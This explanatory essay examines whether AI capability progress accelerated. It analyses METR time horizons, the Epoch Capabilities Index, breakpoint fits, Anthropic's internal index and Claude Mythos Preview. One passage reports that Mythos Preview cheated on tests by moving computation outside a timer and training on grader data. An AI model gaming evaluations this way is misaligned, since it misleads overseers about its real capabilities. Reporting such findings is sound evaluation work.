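Much of the remaining gap could come from whose working time is used to measure a task. METR times people who are new to a project. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better. Only four issues were timed for both groups, so the range is rough. If the companies measured tasks by the time their own experts need, a difference of this size could explain most or all of the OpenAI gap. Naam acknowledges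 that METR expected a difference of up to tenfold, but considers the actual gap too large for that to explain.

A constant gap would not affect the date of a jump, since dividing every horizon by 15 leaves the doubling time unchanged. Naam's claim about growth matters more for dating. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that holds over a longer period, the benchmark trend has overstated recent progress on real work. But five months at one company is a short record, and employees may give models harder work as the models improve, which would hide part of the gain.

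### Human time as a measure of difficulty

A task that takes people longer isn't always harder for a model. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files meaningless names, and made the instructions less detailed. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had led o1 to search for a phrase that didn't match the name of the relevant report. With the less detailed instructions, it searched more broadly.

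Across METR's tasks, how long a task takes humans predicts AI success well. In Kwa and colleagues' analysis, it explains about 80% of the variation in average success rates. But Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video-understanding tasks in which the two had little correlation. METR also notes that horizons on visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. A jump on METR's series is therefore evidence about software and research tasks, not about AI ability in general.

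Even within software, equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard. METR's method assumes that difficulty for a model rises in a straight line, by the same amount with each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 models on the 228 tasks. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a model needs to improve much less to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their method predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did on all 12 of their measures.

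Part of the flat stretch may come from time people spent reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which adds to a task's length without making the problem harder. In the recordings Kwa and colleagues reviewed, these activities took up between a quarter and three quarters of people's time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes.

The flat stretch is unlikely to explain the suspected acceleration, even though the frontier crossed this range in 2023 and 2024, just as the acceleration began. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled abilities were almost identical to the horizons from the standard straight-line method, which cuts through the flat stretch instead of following it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's series.

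*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the broader objection that benchmark data may show only which model is better, not by how much. If so, even the ability estimates cannot establish that progress accelerated, because stretching one part of the scale would change the slope there. Human time was meant to avoid this problem by providing a unit from outside the benchmark. The flat stretch shows that this unit is uneven for at least part of the range, and METR has too few tasks above 16 hours to tell whether the unit is uniform at those lengths.

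## Joining benchmarks into one index and testing for a break, 2025 to 2026

Ho and colleagues combined existing scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, whereas METR had to run every model on its own tasks. Their method became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI now calculates from 41 benchmarks. Because no model needs a score on every benchmark, the scale can cover several years, long enough to look for a change in the rate of progress. The rate seems to have risen in 2024, but the estimated date and size of the change depend on how the researchers joined the benchmarks and which curves they fitted.

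### One scale for models and tests

The statistical model gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It then assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. With a slope of 1, a model must gain 4.4 units of capability to go from 10% to 90%, but with a slope of 4 it needs only 1.1. A test whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, so it separates models well over a short range and then saturates. A wider mix of difficulty makes the slope shallower, so the test takes longer to saturate.

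This is the Elo formula with a test in place of the opponent and an added slope. Psychologists use the same curve in item response theory, which estimates people's ability from their answers to exam questions. Ho and colleagues applied it to average scores on whole tests because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

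A computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. The calculation uses no dates or training compute figures, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

The scores alone can't determine the scale's zero or unit size. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each C − D the same. Doubling them all and halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The public index sets the same two models to 130 and 150, according to Epoch AI, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points. The choice of zero and unit doesn't affect the ratio between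 two rates of progress.

### Linking two models that share no test

Suppose an old model took only test A, a new model took only test B, and a third model took both.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 38% | |
| Linking model | 82% | 18% |
| New model | | 62% |

We set test A's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, and assume for now that test B's slope is also 1. A score of 38% on test A puts the old model at −0.5, and 82% puts the linking model at 1.5. The linking model's 18% on test B puts it 1.5 units below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. The new model's 62% on test B puts it half a unit above that difficulty, at 3.5. It therefore leads the old model by 4 units, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts that the old model would score 3% on test B and the new one 97% on test A, so neither test alone could have measured the gap well.

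Without the linking model, the old model is still at −0.5, but the new one is only known to be half a unit above the difficulty of test B, which could have any value. The new model leads by 4 units if that difficulty is 3 and trails by 1 unit if it is −2. Both values reproduce the two remaining scores exactly.

The computer would still return an answer because the penalty favours values near zero. A very weak penalty would give a difficulty of −0.25 for test B and a lead of 0.75 units for the new model. That figure for the lead would come from the penalty, not from evidence about the two tests, and in this case would hide most of the progress.

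A single linking model is also not enough to find the slope of test B. If the slope were 0.5 instead of 1, the same scores would put the test's difficulty at 4.5 and the new model's capability at 5.5, for a lead of 6 units instead of 4. A second linking model can help, but only if it scores in a useful range. A model with a capability of 1 would be expected to score 12% on test B if the slope were 1 and 15% if it were 0.5, and those scores are hard to tell apart on a test with 100 questions. An error in the slope of a newer test can therefore make recent progress look faster or slower than it was.

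Ho and colleagues keep these links strong by dropping models with three scores or fewer. Relaxing this rule had little effect on most estimates but produced more outliers. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* notes that when two tests were released far apart in time, few models have scores on both, so links between distant periods are the weakest.

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index re-scored only the newest models. This removed its link to older models, so it could no longer show progress since 2023. The website Globaia, which had used the index to chart the leading models, therefore switched to the ECI in November 2026. Anthropic's internal version of the ECI has a milder form of the problem. Few results link its own tests to the public ones, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

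### Errors in a model's score

A model's position on the ECI scale is most precise when it scores near 50% on its tests. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an example from the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, in which a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75 and a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The S-curve is about five times flatter at 95%, so the same error in the test score produces a much larger error in estimated capability. The example probably overstates the error at 95%, because scores vary less near the top of a test.

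Models also have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems, while several Claude models did worse than predicted at working out where photographs were taken. A single number is still a reasonable summary, since Epoch AI reports that the median correlation between two benchmarks is 0.79 within a subject category and 0.68 across categories. But adding many coding tests to the index would raise the scores of models that are good at coding, even if the models hadn't changed.

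Test settings can also affect a model's score. Epoch AI's index gives each model one value, based on its best score on each benchmark, so an old model's value can rise if testers later run it at a higher level of thinking effort, even though the model hasn't changed. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent version with a larger set of tests, treats each level of a model's thinking effort as a separate entry.

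Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so old scores can also change between editions. Llama 3-70B scored 119.1 in the data used for an analysis up to December 2025, and 122.6 in September 2026. Globaia's November 2026 chart gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 122, compared with 126.2 in September. Either the score fell by about four points between editions, or the chart mistakenly shows the June 2023 version, which scored 121.9 in September. As with the Swedish chess list, taking all the scores from one edition removes the drift.

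### Fitting two lines with a break

To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues took the models that led the scale when they came out and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint τ:

frontier score = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ).

The slope is b before the breakpoint τ and b + c after it. The computer tries many dates for τ, finds the best a, b and c for each, and keeps the date with the smallest squared error. Because the two lines must meet, the formula can describe an acceleration but not a level shift.

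The method was tested on simulated data in which the true capability trend was known. In one simulation, 600 models appeared between 2020 and 2030, and each took a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Capability rose linearly until 2027 and then faster. The program received only the test scores and discarded those below 5% or above 95%. It reported an acceleration if the second slope exceeded the first by a chosen ratio.

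With moderate noise, the method detected a doubled rate within two to three months when all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half the standard level to four times that level roughly quadrupled the detection time. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, a fourfold rise took almost as long to detect as a twofold one.

The method also gave many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in five contained a real doubling and the method detected every one, 100 periods would produce 20 correct detections and about 30 false ones, so only about 40% of detections would be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 14%, about 64% would be correct. The method is useful for deciding where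 to look more closely, as Ho and colleagues say, but one positive result is weak evidence of an acceleration.

Early warning also requires the scores to arrive quickly. In the simulations, any model could be scored on any benchmark, regardless of when either appeared, but real models are mostly scored on benchmarks from their own time. Epoch AI adds in its plain-language account of the work that a real acceleration might be gradual, which a method with a single breakpoint would describe poorly.

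### The break in April 2024

On real data from 2023 onwards, the best-fitting break was in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 after it, or roughly 8 and 16 ECI points per year. The reported ratio of 1.95 falls just short of the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues used, so it does not count as a detected acceleration under their rule. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and put the break in mid-2024.

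Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new high score when released. It tested 5,000 possible break dates and chose 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before and 15.5 after. Two lines scored better than one on AIC and BIC, two standard measures that reward a close fit and penalise extra adjustable values, with evidence ratios of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 respectively. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC.

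The date of the break was much less certain than its existence. The 90% interval for the date ran from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, and the interval for the ratio of the slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1.

Much of this uncertainty comes from the sparse early record. Only six of the 17 leaders came out before the break. Four of those date from December 2021 to March 2022, and the other two, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, came out over the next two years. The frontier gained about 10 points a year from DeepMind's Gopher to Claude 3 Opus, but only 4 points a year if the count starts three months later with GPT-3.5. The rate after the break is faster than either figure, but the size of the increase depends heavily on a few old models with very uncertain scores. Gopher's interval, for example, runs from 82 to 110 points.

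### Eight curves and four metrics

A bend can fit past data well without improving predictions, so in April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well they predicted models not yet in the data. In the formulas below, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are values to fit.

| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| One line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
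| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break if BIC prefers them |
| Logarithmic acceleration | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity at t₀ |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to an early part of the record and measured the curve's errors on later models, mainly those from the next six months. It then added one more observation to the fit and repeated the test. To check the ranking of the curves, it left out single models or short stretches of data and noted which other curves could then rank first.

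It applied this procedure to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from the coding test WeirdML V2. On the first three metrics, the reasoning split gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models showed a level shift and a trend two to three times as fast as other models'. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each metric, so the results are stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it followed any particular curve.

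The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. Epoch AI chose the two groups after reasoning models had become important, whereas a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to draw a second line. The split's success shows that the distinction helps organise the record, but doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change.

A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML V2. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on. The three metrics that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can train on the results. The acceleration may therefore be real but narrower than the name "general capability" suggests. However, WeirdML V2 is not strong evidence against acceleration, because it has only about a year of data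 from before reasoning models.

### How release schedules change the slope

Epoch AI repeated the comparison with four versions of each record:

- "State of the art on release" includes each model that beat all earlier ones.
- "Named releases" includes the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they took the lead.
- "Daily maximum" gives every day the best score so far, which stays flat until a better model comes out.
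- "Daily interpolated" draws a straight line between one leader and the next and reads a value from it for every day.

The last version keeps more frequent releases from being mistaken for faster progress. Suppose developers' best systems improve steadily by 12 points a year, but developers release a model every six months in the first year and every month in the second. The daily maximum then rises in two large steps in the first year and twelve small ones in the second. A straight line fitted to each year's daily values rises 9 points in the first year and 11.9 in the second, an apparent acceleration of 32%. Interpolating between the releases gives 12 points in both years.

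When a record has one entry per model, more frequent releases also add more points to its later part, giving that part more influence on the fitted curve. Epoch AI reached the same main conclusions with all four versions, so the release schedule is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration.

### April or September 2024

In a later analysis of scores from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI started the faster trend at 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. It fitted one line to 10 leading non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to 13 leading reasoning models.

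| | Joined lines | Separate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the faster trend | 8 April 2024 | 12 September 2024 |
| How Epoch AI chose the date | Best fit | Release of o1-preview and o1-mini |
| Slower rate, points a year | 8.3 | 6 |
| Faster rate, points a year | 15.5 | 14 |
| Level shift | Not possible | 4.7 points |

On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line is at 132.6. The 4.7-point difference equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

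The two dates differ partly because the fitted lines have different shapes. Joined lines can't jump, so fitting them to data with a jump puts a bend before it. If extended backwards, the two separate lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. A real jump in September would therefore move the bend in the joined lines earlier, and April falls between February and September.

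An apparent mix-up between model versions does not explain the gap between the April and September dates. The data behind the April date have a single entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a score of 132.3 and a date of 24 May 2024. The later table lists two versions, one from May at 127.2 and one from September at 132.7, so the earlier analysis appears to have used the September version's ability for the May version. With that entry removed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet becomes a leader in June, and refitting the joined lines to the corrected record moves the best break only to early May.

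On the corrected record, separate lines that change in September leave about 9% less squared error than the joined lines. Both models have the same number of fitted values, but the difference in error is too small to determine the date.

The scores of non-reasoning models are evidence for an earlier start. Their frontier rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points in the year to GPT-4.5. The slower rate of 6 points a year is an average of these two years. In the second year, non-reasoning models improved almost as fast as the reasoning trend, and o1-preview came out only halfway through that year.

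This does not necessarily mean that a new, faster trend began in early 2024. GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that the next year's models were only catching up, as happened in chess after Rybka 3. GPT-4's score is also uncertain by about five points either way, and if its true score was lower, part of the year that looks flat was a period of steady progress. Epoch AI adds that several changes came within a few months of each other. Developers used more computing power per answer, longer written reasoning, and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. A sorted list of release dates can't separate the effects of these changes.

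The evidence therefore points to faster progress starting sometime in 2024, but not to a particular month. The trend may also have changed since. Globaia lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 points in November 2026, when Epoch AI's September trend would predict about 168. The extra 6 points equal five months of progress at the faster rate. But the two numbers come from different editions of the index, and 174 is at the edge of the 90% range for the next leading model. Telling a level shift from another acceleration would require later models, all scored in one edition.

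### Whether a point has a fixed size

Both the April and September accounts assume that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI considers absolute slopes meaningless, but treats a change in slope as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down.

Like METR's scale, the ECI is open to the objection that test scores may show only the order of models, not the distances between them. Its distances depend on the assumption that scores on every test follow the same S-curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. Under that curve, raising a test score from 85% to 95% takes three times as much capability as raising it from 50% to 60%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, under which the two gains take equal capability. It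 predicted scores about as well as the S-curve, so the data give little reason to prefer either set of distances.

A change of scale can remove the acceleration. The joined lines in Epoch AI's analysis meet at about 129 points. Dividing every distance above that level by 1.85, the ratio of the two slopes, turns them into a single straight line. The predicted scores can stay the same if each test's curve is made steeper by the same factor above 129 points. The claim that progress accelerated therefore assumes that the tests' curves do not all become steeper in this way at the same level of capability.

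That assumption is plausible, since there is no obvious reason for many unrelated tests to change at the same point. But people's impressions do not clearly support the scale. Ho and colleagues put the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1 unit, although many people found the second less impressive. They suggest that people noticed the second gain less because more models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but also warn that the GPT-3 estimate is unreliable.

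Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which are in units of human working time, and found

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

with an R² of 0.85, meaning that capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. By this formula, each doubling of the time horizon takes 0.19 units of capability. The slower trend corresponds to a doubling every 6.4 months and the faster one to a doubling every 3.3 months. The acceleration on METR's own scale, from about seven months to four, is similar.

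This agreement would be strong evidence if the two measures had independent errors, but they may share the same error. METR's scale joins very short tasks, which older models could do, to longer ones that need many steps. The ECI joins older tests of knowledge and language to newer ones with more mathematics, programming and multi-step work. If the newer tests separate models more sharply and the fit does not fully allow for this, both scales will show faster progress as frontier models come to be measured on the newer tests. In the example with tests A and B, underestimating the slope of test B by half increased the new model's lead from 4 units to 6.

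The timing makes this a serious possibility, because the record moved from one generation of tests to another at about the time the slope changed. Of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, 22 came out on or after 11 April 2024, three days after Epoch AI's best estimate of the break. Only one, the science test GPQA Diamond, came out in the preceding 17 months. Testers can run older models on newer tests, so these release dates do not show that the new tests caused the bend.

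The checks that Ho and colleagues ran only partly address this problem. When they randomly dropped benchmarks, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, close to the full estimate of 0.55. This supports the average rate but does not rule out a shared error at the join, because the remaining benchmarks still included old and new ones. They also compared benchmarks that had developer-published results with benchmarks that did not. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference of two or three months' progress that could easily be chance. This is some evidence against heavy tuning to particular benchmarks, which is a different source of error.

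The mathematics index isn't a fully independent check either, because it combines older and newer tests. Epoch AI also scaled it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as on the ECI. The two indices therefore have the same average rate between those models, and only their changes in slope can be compared. WeirdML V2, which is closer to a single, unchanged test, shows no acceleration. That result is consistent with either an artefact shared by the indices or a real acceleration confined to other kinds of work.

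A better check would test models from before and after 2024 on the same set of tasks, with many easy and hard tasks of each kind. If progress on each kind sped up at the same date, a change of tests could not explain it. Refitting the index with different curves would also show whether the break still appears under other reasonable choices of scale.

The objection about units applies less to the level shift, because the shift can be measured in time. In the September 2026 table, o1-mini scores 136.6 on 12 September 2024, and no non-reasoning model matches it until GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Stretching or compressing the scale wouldn't change this lead of five and a half months, because the models would stay in the same order. The lead could still be shorter or longer, because the two models' score intervals overlap and a different mix of tests could reverse their order. The fitted lines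 imply a longer lead of nine months, but that estimate depends on the size of a point.

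## Claude Mythos Preview and the unreleased models of 2026

Epoch AI's public index has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic rated the model on its own version of the index and found it well above the trend of earlier Claude models. For several months, a one-off jump explained the scores about as well as a lasting acceleration did. In November 2026, METR added models that Anthropic had never released, and the acceleration became the more likely explanation.

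### What Anthropic added to Epoch AI's index

The Anthropic ECI, or AECI, uses the same S-curves as Epoch AI's index to place models and tests on one scale. Anthropic combined its own results with public ones. The combined data covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic treats each way of running a model, such as with or without written reasoning, as a separate entry. For the trend, it keeps only a model's highest-scoring entry, and only if that entry beat every earlier Claude model.

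An AECI score for Mythos Preview isn't comparable with a public ECI score for a GPT or Gemini model. Only a few results link the internal tests to the public ones, and an error in those results would shift the scores of all Anthropic's models relative to other companies' models.

The two scales roughly agree for older models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic published later, lists the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and 133 points on AECI. They score 130.0 and 134.3 on Epoch AI's index. This agreement is little help at the top of the scale, where fewer public results are available to align the two indices.

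Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic estimated the error by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The refits show how much the score depends on which existing benchmarks are included, but not how the model would do on harder ones. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable set could make the model look stronger or weaker.

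### How the breakpoint changes the slope ratio

Anthropic looked for an acceleration by fitting two straight lines to its AECI frontier and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. It tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The slopes for the lowest and highest ratios, in AECI points a year, were:

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
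|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Placing the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 hardly changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one, because nearly the same gain above the trend is spread over a much shorter time. Suppose a model scores 6 points above a trend of 15 points a year, and progress then continues at the old rate. Measured from just before the step, the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is 3.4 after two months, 1.8 after six months and 1.4 after a year. A ratio of 4.3 over two months is therefore compatible with a modest step.

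Anthropic recalculated the slope ratio with groups of benchmarks and models removed, and reported that it was relatively stable. It also refitted the index at each past release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. Neither check could show what would happen after Mythos Preview, and Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue.

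### Five months ahead of the trend

The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, gives a figure that depends less on the breakpoint. Anthropic fitted one line to its frontier up to Opus 4.6, using eight models, and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, which at that slope is 0.43 of a year, or about five months, ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, which is within the error bars and equivalent to about four weeks.

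The five-month jump depends on the date assigned to Mythos Preview. If the 5.8 points refer to the announcement on 7 April, dating the same score to the first internal use on 24 February increases the jump to about six and a half months. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. If the same score were instead assigned to a model from early June in a record of general releases, the jump would be only about three months.

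Opus 4.7 made a level shift seem more likely than an acceleration. Only Mythos, a new and larger family of models, was well above the line. If Anthropic had found better methods that improved all its models, Opus 4.7 should have been well above it too. A company that trains a larger model than usual can get a one-off gain from its size, then return to the old rate of progress.

This was reasonable evidence about April but weak evidence about the following months. The two announcements were too close together for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to Opus 4.7. Anthropic could have had a faster way of improving models by then but not yet applied it to the Opus family. Opus 4.7 also scored below Mythos Preview, so it did not advance the frontier, and Anthropic's rules kept the best evidence for a level shift out of the slope ratio.

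Anthropic did not attribute the steeper slope to AI doing its research. The people responsible for the main advances said in interviews that they had received little help from AI models. Anthropic also followed up several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution, and found the contributions smaller than first reported. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview would have come from older models, so the slope up to its release could not measure its own contribution to research.

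### A different jump for each skill

In June 2026, Epoch AI looked for the jump in hacking ability in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure the ability to build exploits, and combined them with a modified version of its index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

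Seven months is longer than the five months on AECI, but the two figures compare the model with different trends, which could easily explain the two-month difference. The contrast within hacking is more informative. Exploit benchmarks show a major advance in spring 2026, but it is unclear whether there was any jump in finding flaws. Few of the tests measure finding flaws, so the lack of a clear jump may be partly due to missing data.

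Anthropic's tests of AI research skills also give conflicting results about the jump. Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview about nine weeks after that, so steady progress would produce roughly equal gains.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a language model | 16.5 times | 34 times | 51.9 times |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot, highest score | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
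| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Forecasting a time series, error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |

Nearly all of the progress on the robot and forecasting tasks came with Mythos Preview, though part of the robot result may be luck, since it is a highest score. On the training code, the speed-up doubled with Opus 4.6 and rose by half with Mythos Preview, so the two gains were about equal in absolute terms. The tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the size of the jump on a combined index can depend on the weight given to each kind of task.

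Two of these results would have been wrong if Anthropic had not read the transcripts. In some attempts at the training task, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured only a lookup. On the forecasting task, it found the data the grader used and trained on it. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before, and it excluded the attempts. When a new version finds a new way to cheat, its score can rise suddenly, and an analyst could mistake that rise for a capability jump.

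Anthropic also found that its software had been limiting models to 200,000 tokens of context, including models that could handle a million. It re-ran Opus 4.6 without the limit before comparing it with Mythos Preview.

### Adding the unreleased models

METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

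METR's wider conclusion also draws on non-public evidence. Most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR had scores for several models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Model 2, whose training finished in July, Model 3, which finished in August or September, and Model 4, which finished in September or October. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors.)

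The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's interval. The unreleased models matter more because they come late in the record, where a level shift and an acceleration predict different scores. The invented example below shows gains since October 2025, assuming an old trend of 15 points a year. In the step column, a model in April 2026 adds 6 points and progress then returns to the old rate. In the acceleration column, progress has been 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025. In the last column, the same step is followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate.

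| Date | Old trend | Step | Acceleration | Step, then faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| July 2026 | 11.3 | 17.3 | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| October 2026 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 28.5 | 25.7 |

In April, the scores expected under a step and under an acceleration differ by less than a point, so Mythos Preview's score could not show which had occurred. By October, they differ by 7.5 points, or half a year of progress at the old rate. thezvi thinks someone with only the public models could still argue that there was a step at Mythos and the rate otherwise stayed the same, but that the internal models rule this out.

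A jump followed by faster progress is much harder to rule out, since it ends less than 3 points below acceleration alone. The ratio of 1.63 between the later and earlier slopes comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), in which the pseudonymous dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos with no later change of slope did not match the data, but a jump followed by the steeper slope matched quite well. When dprkay delayed the change of slope until ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research, the ratio was 1.69.

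The Opus models are also evidence against a permanent gap between two model sizes. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the recent slope was 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Opus 5.5 was close to the Mythos line by September. At those slopes the two lines would soon cross, so dprkay suspects a temporary catch-up, perhaps because Anthropic trained Opus models on Mythos outputs. A catch-up would make progress look faster in the Opus family than at Anthropic's frontier.

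Some of the new points may not be independent. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date as a public model and differ from it by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions built on the same initial training. If so, the pairs help measure the error in a score, but they provide less evidence about the trend than the same number of independent points would.

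### Dates and the earlier trend

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR dated unreleased models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees, since they had no public launch date. This date shows when a model could start helping with research across the company, but it can be later than the end of training or the first use by a small group.

Mixing public release dates with internal dates would distort the slope. If older models were dated by public release and the newest by an internal date six weeks before it would have been released, the slope over a one-year record would rise by about 13%, enough to turn a ratio of 1.7 into 1.9.

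The ratio depends as much on the earlier trend as on the recent one. METR warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger. METR also identified an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022, and adding a strong early model to the fit flattens the trend after it and raises the ratio.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page that began in 2024, offers a possible reason for the slow start. In a post written after METR's report, the pseudonymous author divides Epoch AI's public index by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Each company therefore had one doubling, at different times. Anthropic's could be the same change in training methods arriving later, instead of a new effect of AI helping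 with research.

This explanation fits the start of the acceleration, and METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It is less clear whether it explains the rate in October 2026. By then, according to Brinsa, METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, though this was a subjective estimate. If AI's help grew during the year and the change in training methods kept its full effect, the rate should have kept rising, but it stayed at about twice the old rate. Either the effect of the training change faded as AI's help grew, or the AECI points are too noisy to show the further rise. dprkay favours the view that the rate did rise, from about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 to about double only recently.

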